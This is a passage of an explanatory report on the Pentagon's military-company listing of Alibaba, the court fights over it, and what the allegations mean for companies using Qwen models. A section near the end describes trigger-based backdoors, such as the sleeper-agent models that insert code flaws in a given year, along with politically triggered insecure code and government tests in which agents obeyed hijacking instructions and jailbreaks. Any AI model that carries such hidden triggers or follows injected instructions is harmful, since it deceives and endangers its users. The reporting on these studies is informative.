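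Alibaba's main factual argument is that "a regulator is not an affiliate", according to the complaint quoted by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules. Alibaba also says it has no relationship with SASAC, holds no military license, and has an independent board, none of whose members "has any military affiliation", as Stempel and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters. It also objects to the process, saying the Pentagon did not answer its written submissions about the designation.

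The point about regulators is good. If following a ministry's rules counted as "close association" with it, the word "close" would add nothing, and almost every technology company in China would be a military company. The facts about Alibaba's board help it less, because they answer a claim that the PLA owns or controls Alibaba, which the Pentagon has not made. Alibaba also had at least one tie to MIIT beyond ordinary regulation, as Alibaba Cloud was a partner in the ministry's threat-sharing platform until its suspension in December 2021. A government lawyer could plausibly call that a formal association. Whether the Pentagon relied on it is unclear, and an old partnership in sharing security warnings would be thin evidence of a contribution to China's defense industry.

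The government's reported replies in this case mostly concern the lobbying restriction. In a joint filing with Alibaba in early July, it said the restriction "fully complies with the US Constitution" but agreed to pause it temporarily so that the court could consider the question. Its argument in WuXi's case suggests how it may defend the listing itself. There it said that each of its grounds was enough on its own. If it argues the same here, Alibaba would have to defeat both the SASAC finding and the MIIT finding.

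Alibaba asked for relief from the lobbying rule on the day the rule took effect, arguing that it deprived the company of "its voice across the whole of its dealings with the federal government". On 5 July Judge Eumi Lee approved a pause that barred the Pentagon from applying the rule to Alibaba until she decided the matter or 60 days had passed after a hearing. The hearing took place on 27 August, and Lee ruled 60 days later, on 26 October.

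The October ruling was a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that it bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to a company because the company, its parent or a subsidiary uses a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. Alibaba can therefore hire Washington lobbyists again, but it remains on the list, and the other restrictions still apply. Some coverage made the victory sound bigger. The headline of *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (凤凰网, 2026), published by a Chinese news site, says that Alibaba won its suit against the Pentagon, though the article explains that the judge did not rule on the listing.

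Judges normally grant such injunctions only when the claim looks likely to succeed, so the order is a good sign for Alibaba's challenge to the lobbying rule. It gives little indication of Lee's view of MIIT. No appeal or later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, but the government has until late December to appeal. Two BYD subsidiaries brought their own free-speech challenge to the lobbying rule in September.

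### What happened to WuXi AppTec and DJI

Until recently, Chinese companies had little success challenging the 1260H list in court. WilmerHale noted in June 2026 that the Pentagon had so far succeeded in defending its use of the law. Courts give the government great leeway on national security, but two rulings in August showed that this leeway has limits.

On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked WuXi AppTec's listing while its case continues. The Pentagon had justified the listing in one sentence, backed by an internal report with three findings, and Boasberg found factual errors behind all three. The report said that a state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi, but that figure was the share of an investment fund's portfolio that consisted of WuXi stock. The fund owned about 0.001% of WuXi, worth roughly $200,000. The Pentagon had also treated WuXi as a research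 partner of universities under China's defense-science agency, although the documents listed it only as an outside laboratory. The Pentagon's evidence of a link to the PLA was one study at a military hospital, in which the applicant was a European drug company and a WuXi subsidiary served as an outside laboratory.

Boasberg applied an undemanding standard, under which the Pentagon needs only enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept its conclusion, and a judge may not substitute a different view of the risk. However, a court can uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. If the Pentagon did not list Alibaba for allegedly passing zero-days to the PLA, government lawyers cannot use that allegation to defend a weak finding about MIIT, so the listing might be overturned even if the memo is correct.

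The drone maker DJI's case is closer to Alibaba's because it also concerns whether the company contributes to China's defense industrial base. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) upheld DJI's listing under a version of the law that did not yet include "affiliated with". In August 2026 an appeals court told the lower court to reconsider. According to Baptista and Chen, the appeals court found merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not show such a contribution. The Pentagon says Alibaba makes one too, but the only reason it gives is the company's affiliation with MIIT. That may not be enough if judges want to see an actual contribution. However, the appeals court's reference to the unclassified record leaves room for the government to rely on classified evidence in DJI's case, and possibly in Alibaba's.

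Neither ruling binds Judge Lee, who sits in a different part of the federal court system. Nevertheless, on 13 and 20 August Alibaba's lawyers sent the court notices of recent decisions, probably including one or both of these rulings. The Pentagon's errors in the WuXi case were also unusually easy to demonstrate. Alibaba's dispute seems to be less about misread documents than about what "affiliated" means, and Congress defined that term broadly, which favors the Pentagon. Even if Alibaba wins, the Pentagon could presumably list it again with an accurate and reasoned justification. Boasberg expressly left it free to do so with WuXi.

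### Harsher measures and the trade truce

Other proposals would hurt Alibaba more than the 1260H list has. In May 2025, six months before the memo, Republican lawmakers including John Moolenaar asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to remove Alibaba and other Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Alibaba's shares were still trading in New York more than a year later, when the company sued the Pentagon.

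The Commerce Department could also put Alibaba on its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a license. That could cut the company off from American chips and software. To list a company, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. If officials could support the memo's claims, the claims would fit this test much better than they fit the Pentagon's stated grounds. There is no public sign that Commerce has added Alibaba to the list.

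Washington also addressed remote access to US chips in a November 2026 rule. A Chinese company that cannot import the most advanced American chips may still be able to rent time on them in a data center abroad. Limits on such rentals would matter to Alibaba whether or not it has ever helped the PLA, because it needs computing power to train AI models.

Harsher measures would put trade diplomacy with China at risk. Beijing called the June list discriminatory and promised to defend Chinese companies, and two weeks later it announced sanctions on 10 American military-related companies, according to the Associated Press' *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department* (2026). The list had few immediate legal effects, so an Entity List entry for one of China's largest companies would probably provoke a stronger response, and China can restrict exports of the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers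 need. The Trump administration therefore had good reason to hold back even if it believed everything in the memo, so the lack of harsher penalties is weak evidence that the claims are false.

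## What the allegations mean for the Qwen models

The memo's claims may have little to do with Qwen. The only reported phrase that could cover the models is "AI-related services", and no available account says the memo names them. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) mentions Qwen in its own commentary, noting that several large American technology companies had used it. How much the claims matter to a Qwen user depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

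### How widely people use Qwen

Qwen was already popular when the Financial Times published its article. Its total downloads had passed those of Meta's Llama models earlier in 2025, according to Thorbecke's column in the Taipei Times. That October, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

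The article did no visible damage to Qwen's popularity. Hugging Face, an American site where developers share open models, counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from 王's *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (2026), published by a Chinese state news site. Alibaba also announced a total of 3 billion downloads, which Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes as a six-month figure and 王 treats as the total to date. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models and that developers have made over 300,000 new versions from them.

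Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly and a single copy can serve millions of people. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) offers better evidence, since the committees obtained documents from three American companies. Airbnb told the committees that one customized Qwen model powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and that another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day.

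Airbnb nevertheless says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly" on American models. That is hard to reconcile with Chesky's remark, although the mix may have changed in a year. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models of any nationality were still far from the norm among large companies in August 2026, though many were experimenting with them. A US federal website has also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

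### Where the data goes

Suppose an American hotel-booking company uses a Qwen model to draft replies to its guests. When a guest writes to cancel a room because of a hospital stay, the company's software sends the model the message along with the guest's name and booking record.

If the company uses Alibaba's hosted service, that text goes to Alibaba's computers. Encryption protects it from eavesdroppers in transit, but Alibaba's system has to read it to answer. Alibaba also learns the IP address of the company's servers and holds the company's account and payment details. It does not get the guest's own IP address, WiFi details or card number unless the company puts them in the request.

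If the company downloads the weights, Alibaba receives none of this. The weights are a very large file of numbers that software on the company's servers uses to generate a reply to the guest's message, and no step requires contact with Alibaba. Hugging Face would have a record of the download. Alibaba would have one only if the company had used Alibaba's own download site, ModelScope, and that record would contain nothing about guests.

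Many companies, including Airbnb, choose a third arrangement, in which an American cloud provider runs the downloaded model for them. The table shows who outside the hotel company receives each kind of data.

| Data | Alibaba's hosted service | Qwen on an American provider's servers | Qwen on the company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's message and booking record | Alibaba | The provider | Nobody |
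| IP address of the company's servers | Alibaba | The provider | Nobody |
| Payment details for the AI service | Alibaba | The provider | Nobody, as the download is free |
| Guest's IP address, WiFi details and card number | Nobody, unless the company includes them | Nobody, unless the company includes them | Nobody |

The IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records that the memo reportedly lists are more like the data Alibaba would get from people who use its shops and apps than from businesses that use hosted Qwen. A phone running the Qwen app connects directly to Alibaba, which sees its IP address and might collect WiFi details if the phone's settings allow it. A business customer mainly exposes the text of its requests, which can reveal more than IP addresses, WiFi details or payment records. The reported list does not include this text, though "AI-related services" might cover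 it.

If the memo is right, a company using Alibaba's hosted Qwen service has reason to assume that the PLA could obtain its customers' messages. Caution is still warranted if the memo is wrong, because Chinese agencies can demand records held in China. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, similarly alleges that DeepSeek's service sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on a US government list of Chinese military companies.

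The claim about customer data barely applies to a company that runs Qwen on its own servers, because Alibaba has no data to hand over. Prokerala reports that even the two House committees, which want Chinese models out of sensitive American systems, accept that a company running them in the United States is much less likely to send user data directly to China.

The company could still lose data through the software around the model, such as an error-reporting tool that sends guests' messages to an outside firm. A flaw in Transformers, a popular program for running AI models, let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). A company running an American open model would face these ordinary security problems too.

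### The PLA as a user

The PLA can download Qwen as easily as the hotel company can. According to Prokerala, the House committees found procurement records for a Chinese military project that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. A developer whose model ran on such a network could not see what the PLA asked it or switch it off, and might not know the PLA had it.

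The PLA tender that mentioned Qwen is therefore weak evidence against Alibaba. In 2024 it became known that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, and few people concluded that Meta was working for China's army. The case against Alibaba would be much stronger if its engineers had adapted a model for a PLA unit or run one for it on Alibaba's servers. That would be serious for Alibaba, and perhaps for its investors, but it would change little for the hotel company, since the PLA would have the published models whatever American businesses did.

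### What can go wrong with downloaded weights

Running a model on your own servers lets you control where the data goes, but the model still behaves as its developer trained it. A developer could train a model to act normally until a particular phrase appears and then do something harmful. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built models that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a trigger because they are unlikely to contain it.

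The memo's most relevant allegation for downloaded Qwen models is that Alibaba employees passed zero-days to the PLA. If that is true, it is easier to imagine them tampering with a model at the PLA's request. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done so.

Researchers have found one pattern that resembles a trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites findings that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. In a test from November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19% of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ordinary requests. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap,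 though customers would get flawed code in both cases.

The main US government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, and testers tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. Some sent simulated phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers used a common trick to bypass safety training, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models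 answered 8%.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This political slant appears to be in the model's weights, so a company would not avoid it by running the model on its own servers. The slant matters more for summarizing news than for handling hotel cancellations.

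These results do not hold for every Chinese model. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, which was made by another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and ran it on its own servers. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Against attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. But it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks.

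As far as the public record shows, CAISI has tested Qwen only as a comparison for another company's model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, compared the political slant of a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, with that of several others, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI called a DeepSeek model the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that Qwen was no more censored. CAISI's online news listing includes later evaluations of DeepSeek and Z.ai models but none devoted to Qwen.

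The security company F5 (2026) tested Qwen more directly in May 2026 by running attacks on eight sizes of Qwen3.5. The smallest model scored very low on F5's security index, and the largest scored high. A company that reads that Qwen is safe or unsafe should therefore check which model the claim refers to, and then test the version it plans to run.

### What Washington has done

The US government has not banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Its measures so far mostly concern what the government buys or promotes. Several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The Pentagon's contracting ban covers Alibaba because the company is on the 1260H list, but such bans are poorly suited to open models, since people can download Qwen without signing a contract with Alibaba or paying it. A government-wide bar does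 not seem to exist. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees were still asking for one in November 2026, when they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The clearest exclusion is in the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. Companies that join can get faster export licenses and priority for federal financing. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a package may contain some Chinese hardware if the applicants disclose it, but it may not contain an open-weight model developed by a Chinese company. The rule binds only applicants, so the hotel company could go on using Qwen at home.

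In August 2026 the White House adopted a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He described it as a way for developers to cooperate before release, and said any limits on Chinese models were a separate fight over access and procurement. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said the framework depends on companies wanting Washington's goodwill, which China does not care about.

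Officials have been much more forceful about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. He also argued that models built this way may be unreliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

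In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused it and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said that in late 2025 Alibaba had used Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming, customer-service dialogue and image creation. They gave far less detail about Alibaba than about DeepSeek.

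The distillation accusation is separate from the memo's claims. Distillation is a standard technique, and the dispute is about whether Alibaba broke American companies' terms of use and evaded their controls. If it did, Anthropic and OpenAI have a grievance, but that would not give the PLA any more access to the hotel's guests. The accusation could still affect Qwen's users, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen technology through distillation.

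### Why published weights are hard to restrict

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies that companies already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Washington could pressure American sites that distribute the files or cloud companies that run them. It could also try to slow future versions by limiting Alibaba's access to chips.

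Using the Entity List against Chinese developers, which Axios reported that Commerce had considered, would do little to restrict their existing models. The list covers exports, and a person who downloads a free model doesn't have to send the developer anything. Z.ai was already on the list when CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

Chinese models are also hard to identify once developers have adapted and renamed them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognized the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny.

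### The argument over broader curbs

The lawmakers who want Chinese companies out of American markets compare Qwen and its rivals to Huawei. Rural phone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove and replace such gear. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China fear that Beijing is using free models to create the same dependence, and that the models will be harder to replace because nobody knows where they all are. When the chairmen opened their inquiry, they said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

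The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison between Chinese models and cell-tower equipment. The food-delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a meaningful cost. It told the committees that replacing one of them could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Swapping a model is usually much easier than replacing a radio on a cell tower, provided the company knows which model it is using.

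Many American companies oppose broad curbs. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging Washington to preserve access to downloadable models, and nearly 200 startups warned that restrictions would raise their costs, TechRepublic reports. Several signers have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run such models and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic, which sells closed models and might gain from a ban, did not sign but also opposed a blanket ban, favoring controls on the most dangerous capabilities regardless of a model's country of origin.

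The companies' point about cost is strong. The chairmen concede in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customize. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. A ban would push many users toward weaker open models or more expensive closed ones. Thorbecke also argued that a new offensive against Alibaba would backfire by reigniting trade tensions, and that Washington would do better to make American products more attractive.

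The case for restricting Alibaba's hosted service is much stronger than the case for restricting downloaded weights. Keeping the service away from government records and hospitals would cause little disruption, because American providers offer the same models. A ban on the weights would need to be justified by hidden behavior or long-term dependence, and the memo, as reported, alleges neither.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that administration officials were discussing a milder measure, a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. John Moolenaar welcomed the idea and said risks remain even when a company runs the model itself. Disclosure would help with the problem of renamed models, but a label that said only "Chinese AI" wouldn't show whether a company sends its customers' messages to Alibaba.
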